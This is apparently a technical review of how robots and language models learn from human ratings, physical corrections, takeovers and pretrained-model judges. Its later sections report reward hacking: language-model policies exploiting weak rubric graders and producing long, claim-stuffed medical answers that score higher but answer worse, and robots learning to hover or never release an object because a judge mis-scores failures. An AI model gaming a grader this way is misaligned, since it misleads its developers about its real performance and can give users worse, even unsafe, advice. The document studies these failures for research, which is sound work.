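| Action | Value | Rating while the robot nearly always runs away | Rating once it nearly always comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run away | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Turn to face the owner | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| Come | 10 | +10 | 0 |

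The owner praises the robot for turning at first and disapproves of it later, while praise for coming fades. Suppose a TAMER agent has learned from the early ratings to predict 10 for coming and 5 for turning, so it always comes. The owner now takes this for granted and gives it only a +1. If each rating moves the prediction halfway towards the new number, two of these ratings lower the prediction for coming to 5.5 and then 3.25. That is below the 5 for turning, so the robot stops coming, although the owner has only ever praised it for coming.

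COACH avoids this by changing the policy directly. After a rating $f$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Any positive rating makes the action more likely, and a small one just has a smaller effect.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same failure on a real wheeled robot. They trained it with TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers, so this is weak evidence about how COACH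 works for ordinary users.

The dog study does not fit COACH's assumption perfectly either. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, but people rated it clearly below 0, apparently because they judged the step partly against the route they wanted. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues considered trainers whose ratings reflect the desired policy, the immediate reward or the advantage. They found that COACH can behave suboptimally with each kind of rating, and proved that a modified version converges for all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that see only raw pixels from Minecraft.

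### Pushing a robot's arm

A rating shows the robot that something is wrong, but a push also shows it what to change. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that carries a coffee mug too high above a table, so a person pushes its arm down. A conventional controller yields to the push but returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward is wrong.

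Their reward is a weighted sum of features such as height above the table. The robot first estimates the path the person wants by bending the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push. It then updates the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right]$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned path, $\xi_H$ is the corrected path, $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

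Suppose the features are the mug's average height and its average distance from a laptop, both in metres. The weights are (0, 1), so the robot cares only about the laptop and carries the mug high to keep it away. Its path has features (0.6, 0.3), and the push changes them to (0.4, 0.25). With $\alpha = 2$, the new weights are

$$(0,\,1) + 2\,(-0.2,\,-0.05) = (-0.4,\;0.9)$$

Under the old weights, the original path scored 0.30 and the corrected one 0.25. Under the new weights, they score 0.03 and 0.065, so the robot keeps the mug low after the person lets go. But the weight on distance from the laptop also fell, only because lowering the mug brought it closer to the laptop. The person may have had no opinion about the laptop.

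In a user study, people corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Learning from their pushes significantly reduced the effort and time they spent correcting the arm in all three tasks. The researchers had chosen the features in advance and told participants which behaviour to aim for. A robot in someone's home might have no feature for what the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even a robot that tracks its uncertainty can fail in this case, because it assumes that one of its hypotheses is right. For example, if somebody pushes the arm to keep it from blocking their view, a robot with features only for height and laptops will misinterpret the push as a correction about those features.

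### Copying the helper or penalising the takeover

A person who takes over the controls can provide whole sequences of corrective actions. HG-DAgger, a method by Michael Kelly and others, adds these actions to the training data and trains the agent to copy them. This addresses the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, because the person acts in states that the agent's mistakes have led to. In theory, a cloned policy's losses can grow with the square of the task's length, but with such corrections they grow in proportion to the length.

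An agent that copies human corrections depends on the human's skill. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver learns to brake hard rather than avoid the situation. Luo and colleagues argue that recognising a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, so their method uses takeovers as the reward signal. The agent receives −1 for the step before a takeover and 0 for every other step, with no task reward.

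They tested this in simulation with artificial helpers of varying skill. The scores below are scaled so that a reference expert gets about 100, except for the pen task, where they are success rates.

| Task | Helper's own level | RLIF, well-timed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Two-legged walker | 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
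| Two-legged walker | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| One-legged hopper | 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |

With well-timed takeovers, a helper who could barely walk trained an agent that walked as well as the reference expert. Copying poor helpers made the agent worse. An agent that cloned only the recordings used to start training scored 44.5 on the walker, 64.8 on the hopper and 54.1 on the pen.

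The well-timed takeovers depended on good value estimates, however. The program that decided when to intervene estimated the value of actions separately from the helper's own skill, and in the walker tests it based its estimates on data at the 110 level. With estimates from data at the 60 level, the agent with the weakest helper scored 66.8, and at the 10 level it scored 33.6. RLIF therefore tolerates a helper who acts badly only if the takeovers are still well judged. Luo and colleagues prove that RLIF's guarantee is at least as good as the one for copying, but they assume that the helper's own actions would not provoke a takeover, which is unlikely to hold for a helper who often falls over.

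RLIF also learned from when real people intervened. On a physical arm, after about 20 minutes of training, it fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

### Adding a task reward

Many recent systems combine takeovers with a reward for success. The best known is HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and others introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It keeps demonstrations and takeovers in one store and all experience from practice in another, and trains on equal amounts from each. The agent therefore sees successful steps more often than it would in early practice alone, where they are rare. It learns from the human actions through reinforcement learning, so it can depart from them if it finds actions that earn more reward.

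Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, argue that the value of copying changes during a task. When people hang a decorative knot on a hook, they pick it up in much the same way every time, but their movements vary a lot near the hook. Their method, SiLRI, copies people where they are consistent and relies on reinforcement learning where they are not. The policy minimises

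$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\left[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\beta(s)$ is the average human action in state $s$, as estimated by a network, and $\lambda(s)$ is the weight on copying. The weight rises when the squared distance from the human action exceeds $6\sigma + 0.1$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of human actions in that state, and falls otherwise. A spread of 0.05 allows a squared distance of 0.4, while a spread of 0.3 allows 1.9. In the two tasks for which Zhao and colleagues plot it, the average $\lambda$ rose above 1 early in training and later settled near 0.3, which gives copying about 23% of the total weight.

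In eight tasks on real robot arms, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, SiLRI reached 100% after an hour, while HG-DAgger's success rate dropped to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated, and HIL-SERL never completed the task unaided. This was a hard test for HIL-SERL because Zhao and colleagues let the arm move objects up to 30 cm and rotate freely, whereas earlier studies had used much smaller workspaces. They also compared a skilled and an unskilled helper on a pushing task. Averaged over the two, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time late in training and HG-DAgger 63%, and HG-DAgger's results varied much more. Two helpers are too few to measure the effect of skill precisely.

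Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, read a takeover as a preference. At that moment the person's action $a_p$ is better than the action $a_w$ that the policy proposed, even if $a_p$ is far from ideal. For the policy's current action $a$, they add the loss

$$\beta(s)\left(\lVert a - a_p\rVert - \lVert a - a_w\rVert\right)$$

which pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. Here $\beta(s)$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. If the agent's value estimate puts the person's action 2 points above the policy's current one, training pushes the weight towards 0.88. If the policy's action is 2 points better, the target is 0.12, so the person's influence fades as the agent overtakes them.

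Mo and colleagues compared the final policies, without human help, on three tasks with a real arm.

| Method | Trains on a task reward | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | No | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | No | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HIL-SERL | Yes | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | Yes | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | Yes | 100% | 70% | 68% |

On the sandbag task, OHP-RL and SiLRI had almost the same success rate when people moved the arm towards the goal. When people gave coarser help, only moving the arm to a safe area, SiLRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. A policy that copies these corrections learns to retreat, whereas treating them only as better than the alternative leaves it freer to do something else.

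### Late reactions and silence

Helpers often react late because they get distracted, notice a small error only after it has grown, or wait to see whether the agent will recover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path until someone grabs the controls just before it hits a tree. The robot can learn from the recording how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the path. In the paper's tests with a simulated humanoid and equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 with prompt takeovers and 3,343 with late ones.

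Penalising takeovers should work better than copying the human's corrections when people take over late, because reinforcement learning carries the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mistake made 30 steps before the penalised step still receives 74% of the penalty if it reliably leads to a takeover. However, the agent also undervalues harmless actions in those 30 steps until it has seen them in runs that ended well.

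In Zhu and colleagues' method, LfDI, the helper labels each takeover from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). LfDI then learns a cost for each action by comparing segments with the Bradley–Terry formula. A segment that provoked a takeover at level 2 should get a higher cost than one that a helper at level 1 or 2 let pass. It need not get a higher cost than one that a helper at level 3 let pass, since that helper tolerated more.

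With human helpers on a simulated highway, 34% of LfDI's drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% of HG-DAgger's. LfDI's figure was 58% with rougher delay labels. These results took more than 2,200 takeovers, a lot of supervision for a simple two-dimensional driving game.

EIL, a method that treats the moments before a takeover as bad and the rest as good, had the worst result on the highway. It failed in every drive, probably because late takeovers left many dangerous moments labeled as good. On a roundabout, EIL failed less often than HG-DAgger (30% against 36%), so treating the absence of a takeover as approval doesn't always work so badly.

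TAMER makes no update when no rating arrives, since the trainer might have stopped paying attention or left. In RLIF, by contrast, a step without a takeover earns 0, the highest reward available, even though helpers sometimes hold back on purpose. Zhao and colleagues found that correcting every small mistake made policies overly reliant on help. They therefore told helpers not to intervene the first time the robot went badly off course, but to let it explore until time ran out. Under RLIF's scheme, every step of that exploration would earn the highest reward.

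MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. This makes a lack of feedback even harder to interpret, because trainers may be tired or may now take good behaviour for granted. *UniIntervene* (2026) reduces the workload by training a model to detect when a robot has stopped making progress and steer it towards promising states from past takeovers. It improved success on real robot tasks with substantially fewer human interventions. Its corrections still depend on those takeovers, so gaps in the help people gave can persist.

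### Avoiding takeovers instead of doing the task

An agent trained only to avoid takeovers gets no reward for finishing a task. Suppose a helper takes over when a peg jams but not when the arm hovers above the hole. If 30% of attempts jam, trying to insert the peg gives an average reward of −0.3 and hovering gives 0, so the agent will hover. RLIF's success with the real peg suggests that its helper did not allow this, and Luo and colleagues say that people intervened whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly. Learning the task thus depends on the helper treating idleness as a mistake. *UniIntervene* concludes that slow, unproductive exploration is a bigger problem in real-world training than catastrophic failure, so idleness is not rare.

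An agent can be too cautious without stopping altogether. LfDI's cars drove slightly more slowly than HG-DAgger's, and Zhu and colleagues warn that setting the costs too high makes an agent overly conservative.

A reward for success removes the incentive to hover, and Mo and colleagues' results support including one. In their tests, HACO, which learns from takeovers without a task reward, almost never succeeded. OHP-RL's success rate at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34% when they removed the part of the policy's training that used the task reward. They did not test RLIF, so the results don't show that takeovers alone are always insufficient.

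The takeover rate is a poor measure of progress because it also falls when the helper loses interest. Zhao and colleagues count a run as successful only if the robot completes it without help, which they say earlier studies did not do.

### Where a correction becomes a demonstration

A corrective action is a partial demonstration because it records what a person did in a particular state. A method that copies it is imitating that person. Even RLIF, whose penalty depends only on when the helper intervenes, stores the helper's actions and learns from them. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that their update matches an existing method for learning from demonstrations if the corrected path is treated as the demonstration. Ratings, by contrast, contain no example of what to do.

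Several leading systems also start from complete demonstrations.

| Method | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER and COACH | No demonstrations | Ratings |
| RLIF | 5 imperfect runs on the real robot; 10 to 50 expert runs in simulation | Takeovers |
| HIL-SERL | Full demonstrations | Takeovers and a success reward |
| SiLRI | 20 full demonstrations per task | Takeovers and a success reward |
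| OHP-RL | A small set of successful demonstrations | Takeovers and a success reward |

A newer system, *ReF-HIL* (2026), also begins with 20 successful demonstrations per task. Zhao and colleagues also tell the helper to demonstrate the whole task during training, in the first three to five runs and again whenever the robot has failed five times in a row. These systems reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs, but they don't show that it can learn such tasks without any.

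Like demonstrations, takeovers also require someone who can control the body. Zhu and colleagues used a trained policy as the helper for their humanoid because the task was too difficult for people. A person can press a button to disapprove when a simulated humanoid starts to topple, but cannot take over all its joints to prevent the fall.

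## Rewards from pretrained models

Ratings and takeovers require a person to watch the agent while it trains. A pretrained model can do much of this watching instead. For robots, it is usually a vision-language model, which takes text with pictures or video as input and has been trained on a large collection of both. It can judge how well the robot does a task from the designer's one-sentence description, without a new set of success pictures for each task. However, the agent also trains on any mistakes in the model's judgments.

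### Scoring a scene against a sentence

The simplest method uses a model such as CLIP, which turns an image into one list of numbers and a sentence into another of the same length. CLIP has learned from captioned pictures to give matching pairs similar lists. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$r = \frac{\phi(I)^{\top}\psi(x)}{\lVert\phi(I)\rVert\,\lVert\psi(x)\rVert}$$

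where $I$ is the camera image and $x$ is the text goal. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) gives the example of MineCLIP, a version of CLIP that researchers fine-tuned on videos of the game Minecraft. It scores how well the agent's view matches a goal such as "collect wood". Such scores are often noisy and depend heavily on how the designer words the goal.

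An image can also match an instruction before the task is finished. An apple next to a bowl, for example, already matches most of "put the apple in the bowl". Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspect a similar problem in a method they tried and rejected, which rewarded the robot when the video made the words of the instruction more probable. Seeing an apple in the video probably makes the word "apple" likely, whatever the robot does with it.

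Their main method asks about completion directly. The model receives the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and has to decide whether the statement is true. The program doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads off the probability that the next word is "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to step } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

The reward is the natural log of the probability that a pretrained model assigns to "True", so a probability of 2% gives a reward of −3.9 and 70% gives −0.36. Nobody has to train a reward model. When Chen and colleagues paired 150 successful videos with the right instructions, the average reward was −1.68, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 19%. With instructions from other tasks, the average fell to −5.04, or about 0.65%.

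GVL, an older method than TOPReward, shuffles the frames of a video and has the model write a progress percentage for each. When both methods used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames was 0.32 for GVL and 0.94 for TOPReward. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models are better at understanding video than at writing numbers. But putting the question in the usual chat format can make TOPReward much less accurate, which may be why it did worse than GVL on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where that format is required.

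### Comparing two outcomes

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) puts a vision-language model in the place of the person who compares behaviours:

1. The agent practises, and the program stores camera images.
2. The program gives the model two images and the text goal. The model describes how well each image achieves the goal.
3. A second query contains this description and asks which image is better.
4. A reward model learns from the answers by Bradley–Terry fitting, and the agent trains on its predictions.

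The large model only has to answer questions about selected pairs, while the smaller reward model scores every step. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), a survey, says that models usually compare alternatives more reliably than they assign absolute scores. But the comparisons may not be consistent with any set of scores. If the large model prefers image A to B, B to C and C to A, any reward model will contradict at least one of these choices.

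### Models trained to rate progress

Researchers can also fine-tune a vision-language model to produce rewards. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL to take a task description and a video of a robot's finished attempt, and rate the attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). A rating of 4 means the final state misses one minor requirement. They chose five levels because, in simulation, robots learned faster from a model trained to rate progress than from one trained to judge only success or failure.

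Large collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues used them to create examples of failure. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot rates 5 for that instruction. The same video shows only partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and rates 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". Other examples cut the video off before the robot finishes. This is the reverse of hindsight replay, which relabels failures as successes. Without these artificial failures, the average error of the 4-billion-parameter version of their model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels.

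The best version, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.67 levels on 2,831 attempts whose ratings a person had checked. GPT-5 mini came second among the 22 models at 0.69. GPT-5 scored 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for robotics, scored 0.91. These general models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The best model's error also varied a lot between sets of tasks. It was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set with two-armed robots.

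Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model to score an attempt while it is still going on. For an expert demonstration with $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

so the fourth of eight frames counts as 50% complete. A failed attempt has no such natural scale, and Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons. It learns to prefer a success to a failure, a video that matches the instruction to one that doesn't, and a video running forwards to one that partly rewinds. The comparisons require no human labelling beyond what the original recordings already had. The training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, with people's movements among them.

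In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made three specialised models from the same version of Qwen3-VL. One estimates progress in steps of 10%, one detects whether the task is complete, and one identifies which of two frames is closer to the goal. All three were trained using the order of frames in videos from 24 sources.

### Reward formulas written by language models

A language model can also write code that computes the reward, instead of judging each attempt. The model receives a description of the task and a list of the quantities the code can read, such as joint angles and positions. Text2Reward and Language to Rewards work this way. Eureka, introduced in 2023, repeatedly improves the code by training a policy with it, giving the training results to the language model and prompting it for a better version.

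For example, if the training record of a simulated walker shows long runs with almost no forward movement, the language model can infer that the walker is standing still and reduce the bonus for not falling. This process still needs a measure, such as the distance walked, to show whether a revision has helped.

Zhang and colleagues describe two successors. Code as Reward uses a vision-language model to write reward code from visual descriptions of the task. ELEMENTAL has the model write the reward features and then fits their weights to demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning.

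A person can read and edit such code, and it runs quickly. It works best in simulation, where exact positions and contacts are available. In a real kitchen, there may be no variable for whether a plate is clean. Zhang and colleagues warn that the code can then run exactly as written and still reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a walking reward that omits the arms is incomplete whether a person or a model writes it.

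### Results on robots

Three 2026 studies used the judgements of vision-language models as rewards to train policies by trial and error. All three started with a policy that could already do the task some of the time.

| Study | Task | Success before | Success after, by source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | Gemini Robotics-ER 10%, RoboReward 50%, person 75% |
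| Lee and colleagues | Open a drawer | 10% | Gemini Robotics-ER 45%, RoboReward 80%, person 90% |
| Liang and colleagues | A one-stage task | 20% | RoboReward 55%, Robometer 85% |
| Liang and colleagues | A two-stage task | 20% | RoboReward 20%, Robometer 70% |
| Wu and colleagues | Long tasks in simulation | 55.6% | TOPReward 51.1%, RoboReward 53.4%, Robometer 57.4%, Large Reward Models 58.9%, true reward 60.7% |

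The gains on real robots are large. With Robometer, the policy improved from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. Human judgement still worked better than RoboReward, though on the drawer task by only 10 points, or two of the 20 test trials. In the simulated tasks, training with RoboReward or TOPReward made the policy worse.

Each study's own model won its comparison, so the ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller version of RoboReward, which was less accurate in Lee and colleagues' tests. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy for each reward, so their model's 1.5-point lead over Robometer could easily be due to chance.

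Wu and colleagues also used their progress model more cautiously on real robots. They recorded 60 attempts per task by the existing policy, scored them with the model, and trained the policy to copy the better ones. Success rose on all four tasks, including from 47% to 62% on opening a drawer. When they scored the same attempts with ordinary Qwen3-VL instead, the effect depended on the task. Success fell to 18% on the drawer, but rose from 8% to 95% on pulling a tissue from a box, compared with 88% when the specialised model did the scoring.

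### What the tests measure

Researchers usually test a progress model on recorded videos before using it to train a robot. A common test checks whether later frames in a video of a successful attempt score higher than earlier ones. A model that scored frames only by elapsed time would pass this test perfectly, but it would give a robot that made no progress the same score as one that succeeded in the same amount of time.

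Zhang and colleagues separate several properties that different tests measure. The last column shows how a mere clock would do.

| Test | Question | Would a clock pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Frame order | Do later frames of a success score higher? | Yes |
| Progress labels | Do scores match the labelled percentage? | Yes, if the labels come from elapsed time |
| Ranking | Do successes score above partial and failed attempts? | No |
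| Wrong instruction | Does the score fall if the text describes another task? | No |
| Missing evidence | Does the model indicate when it can't see enough to judge? | No |
| Policy training | Does a robot trained on the score improve? | No, since all behaviour earns the same |

In Liang and colleagues' results, how closely a model's scores followed frame order was a poor guide to how well it recognised failure. They trained one version of their model only to predict progress, one with comparisons added, and one with failed attempts in the data as well. All three followed frame order about equally well on successful videos, with correlations between score and time of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94. They also compared each version's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts with the correct one, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The agreement was 0.31, 0.54 and 0.64. If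 there were no ties, the first version put about 66% of pairs in the right order and the third about 82%.

Training a policy with a reward is the most practical way to test it, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how the robot explores, how its policy works and how people reset the scene between attempts. A crude reward may help a robot that needs only rough guidance.

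Even on the same test, different groups can report very different results. Chen and colleagues report a frame-order correlation of 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer, while Liang and colleagues report 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer. Both groups ran TOPReward on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, but they used different videos and correlation formulas. TOPReward's sensitivity to formatting might also explain some of the gap.

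### False successes and other failures

Scoring a failed attempt as a success is more dangerous than an ordinary error because the robot can learn to repeat the failure. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the gripper missed the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, the model wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled, apparently filling in what usually happens next.

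In another example, the model gave a 5 to a robot that was still holding the monkey above the towel. Suppose the model always makes this mistake. Suppose also that a robot trying to put the monkey down succeeds half the time, for a rating of 5, and otherwise drops it in the wrong place, for a rating of 2. Trying earns 3.5 on average, while holding the monkey in the air earns 5 every time, so training teaches the robot not to let go.

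Average error is a poor guide to this risk. A judge that scores 80% of attempts correctly but gives the other 20%, all complete failures, a 5 instead of a 1 has an average error of 0.8, slightly better than GPT-5's. A robot that learns to repeat those failures can still earn the maximum reward without doing the task. Liang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a robot with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The program also used the score to detect success, so it ended those attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

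In these experiments, the vision-language model that supplied the reward stayed fixed while the policy changed. VICE trained its classifier to treat its false successes as failures, and human comparisons can correct a reward model during training. A frozen vision-language model is not corrected unless someone checks its scores and retrains it.

Progress models' scores can also track elapsed time instead of progress, because many of these models learn from labels such as $t/T$, the fraction of the recording that has elapsed. Suppose a robot in a 20-second demonstration reaches a hole in 4 seconds, spends 15 seconds aligning a peg and pushes it in during the last second. The label climbs from 20% to 95% while the peg barely moves. A model trained on such recordings may reward a robot for hovering near the hole. Robometer also trains on rewound videos, which show progress being undone, and its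 scores did level off in some attempts where the robot stalled. But its labels for successful attempts still rise at a constant rate.

Speed limits how often a pretrained model can supply rewards. On a workstation graphics processor, Wu and colleagues' progress model took about 0.36 seconds per query. The model that compares two frames took about 7 seconds because it wrote out its reasoning first. A controller that acts thirty times a second, like *DeepMimic*'s, would take about 11 actions during the shorter query and more than 200 during the longer one. Wu and colleagues computed a new score only every ten steps and reused it in between. Querying twice as often brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the scene had hardly changed.

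Many tasks also require memory. If a robot has to put three identical cups in a cupboard and the camera can't see inside, picking up the first cup looks just like picking up the second. Zhang and colleagues note that a model without a record of earlier events may give both moments the same score. Even a model that is given video of the whole attempt may process only a few of its frames. Robometer uses eight, so in a one-minute attempt they are about 8.6 seconds apart, and the robot could drop a cup and pick it up again between two of them. The model also can't detect an insecure grip until the object visibly slips.

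### AI feedback and rubrics for language models

Language-model developers use pretrained models as judges for tasks that no program can check. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares two answers in place of a person, and the rest of the training is the same as with human comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and style preferences, which the policy can learn to exploit.

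Rubric grading breaks the judgement into parts. Each question comes with a list of criteria, and a grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise. A developer can see why an answer scored as it did, which a single overall score does not reveal.

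Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a policy exploits the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they asked three frontier models to check the criteria that the grader had newly accepted. They counted an acceptance as wrong only if all three rejected it.

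With the weak grader, the share of wrong acceptances rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. The training reward kept rising while the score from the three checkers levelled off. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with up to 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader about as much. The checkers can also be wrong, but they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

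Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 53,447 wrong acceptances into three types. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, the answer covered the right topic but not the specific claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both graders, so a better grader makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

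A good grader also can't make up for a bad rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that when a language model writes the criteria, it may omit an essential one or word it so loosely that a poor answer passes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, with the stronger grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, so the trained model learned to write longer answers with more claims.

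*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for separate criteria. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to send the patient to hospital. An answer that meets this criterion and four others scores 0.5, while an answer that omits it but meets eight others scores 0.8. The paper measured this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

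Training on such a reward raised the rubric score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening its answers by 42% did not help.

The paper's remedy gives credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets each of the other two half the time, independently. Meeting the third adds an average of a quarter of the group's weight. If the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 81%. This encourages the policy to complete a group instead of collecting easy points across the list. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such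 as delaying urgent care. The method raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The physicians' score was still well below 54.1, partly because points for different groups still add up.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. For example, a policy can satisfy the criterion "well organised" by starting every answer with a bulleted summary, regardless of the answer's content.

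Rubric training does not always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative and professional writing. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so it is unclear whether training helped on those questions.

### Demonstrations by another route

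A designer can give RoboReward or Robometer a new task in one sentence, but both models learned to recognize success largely from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues began with recordings of successful robots and gave each one a score of 5. Robometer's progress labels come from expert recordings, and Large Reward Models learned from the order of frames in successful videos. TOPReward needs no such training, but its test on real robots used 50 demonstrations per task, and its score only determined how strongly the policy copied each step.

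The policies had also learned from demonstrations before training on the new reward. The robot that moved the toy monkey succeeded in 5% of trials before this training because it had learned to imitate a large collection of robot recordings. An untrained arm might never have picked up the toy, leaving no success to reward.

The advantage is that other people have already made these recordings, often with other robots and for other tasks. Neither the judge nor the policy in Lee and colleagues' study had seen the two test tasks. Demonstrations of common work, such as picking up objects and opening drawers, can therefore be collected once and shared. This helps less with bodies and movements that few people have recorded. Robometer's training data consist mainly of arms and hands moving objects, and a steady walk has no final frame to count as 100%. For a simulated humanoid, it may be more promising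 to have a pretrained model write reward code, since the simulator can supply the speed, height and joint angles that the code needs.

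## Curiosity, novelty and other signals the agent generates itself

An agent can compute a reward from its own experience alone, for example from how surprising its last observation was. Unlike a pretrained judge, such an intrinsic reward doesn't depend on recordings or labels that people made earlier. It is also available from the first step of training, when an agent has no successes to learn from. PEBBLE's agent used an intrinsic reward to explore before people began comparing clips of its behavior. But an intrinsic reward contains no information about what people want, so it can replace only part of what a demonstration supplies.

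### Surprise, novelty and control

A curious agent trains a model to predict what happens next and earns more where the model does badly. The simplest reward is the prediction error,

$$r = \lVert f(s,a) - s' \rVert$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the predicted next state and $s'$ the actual one. Suppose a robot predicts that a ball will roll 10 cm when pushed, and it rolls 50 cm. The first push earns 40. After many pushes the prediction is only 1 cm off, so the robot does better to try something else. Another version trains several predictors and rewards the variance of their predictions. Five predictors that expect 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 cm have a variance of 200, which shrinks towards 0 as they all learn how far the ball rolls.

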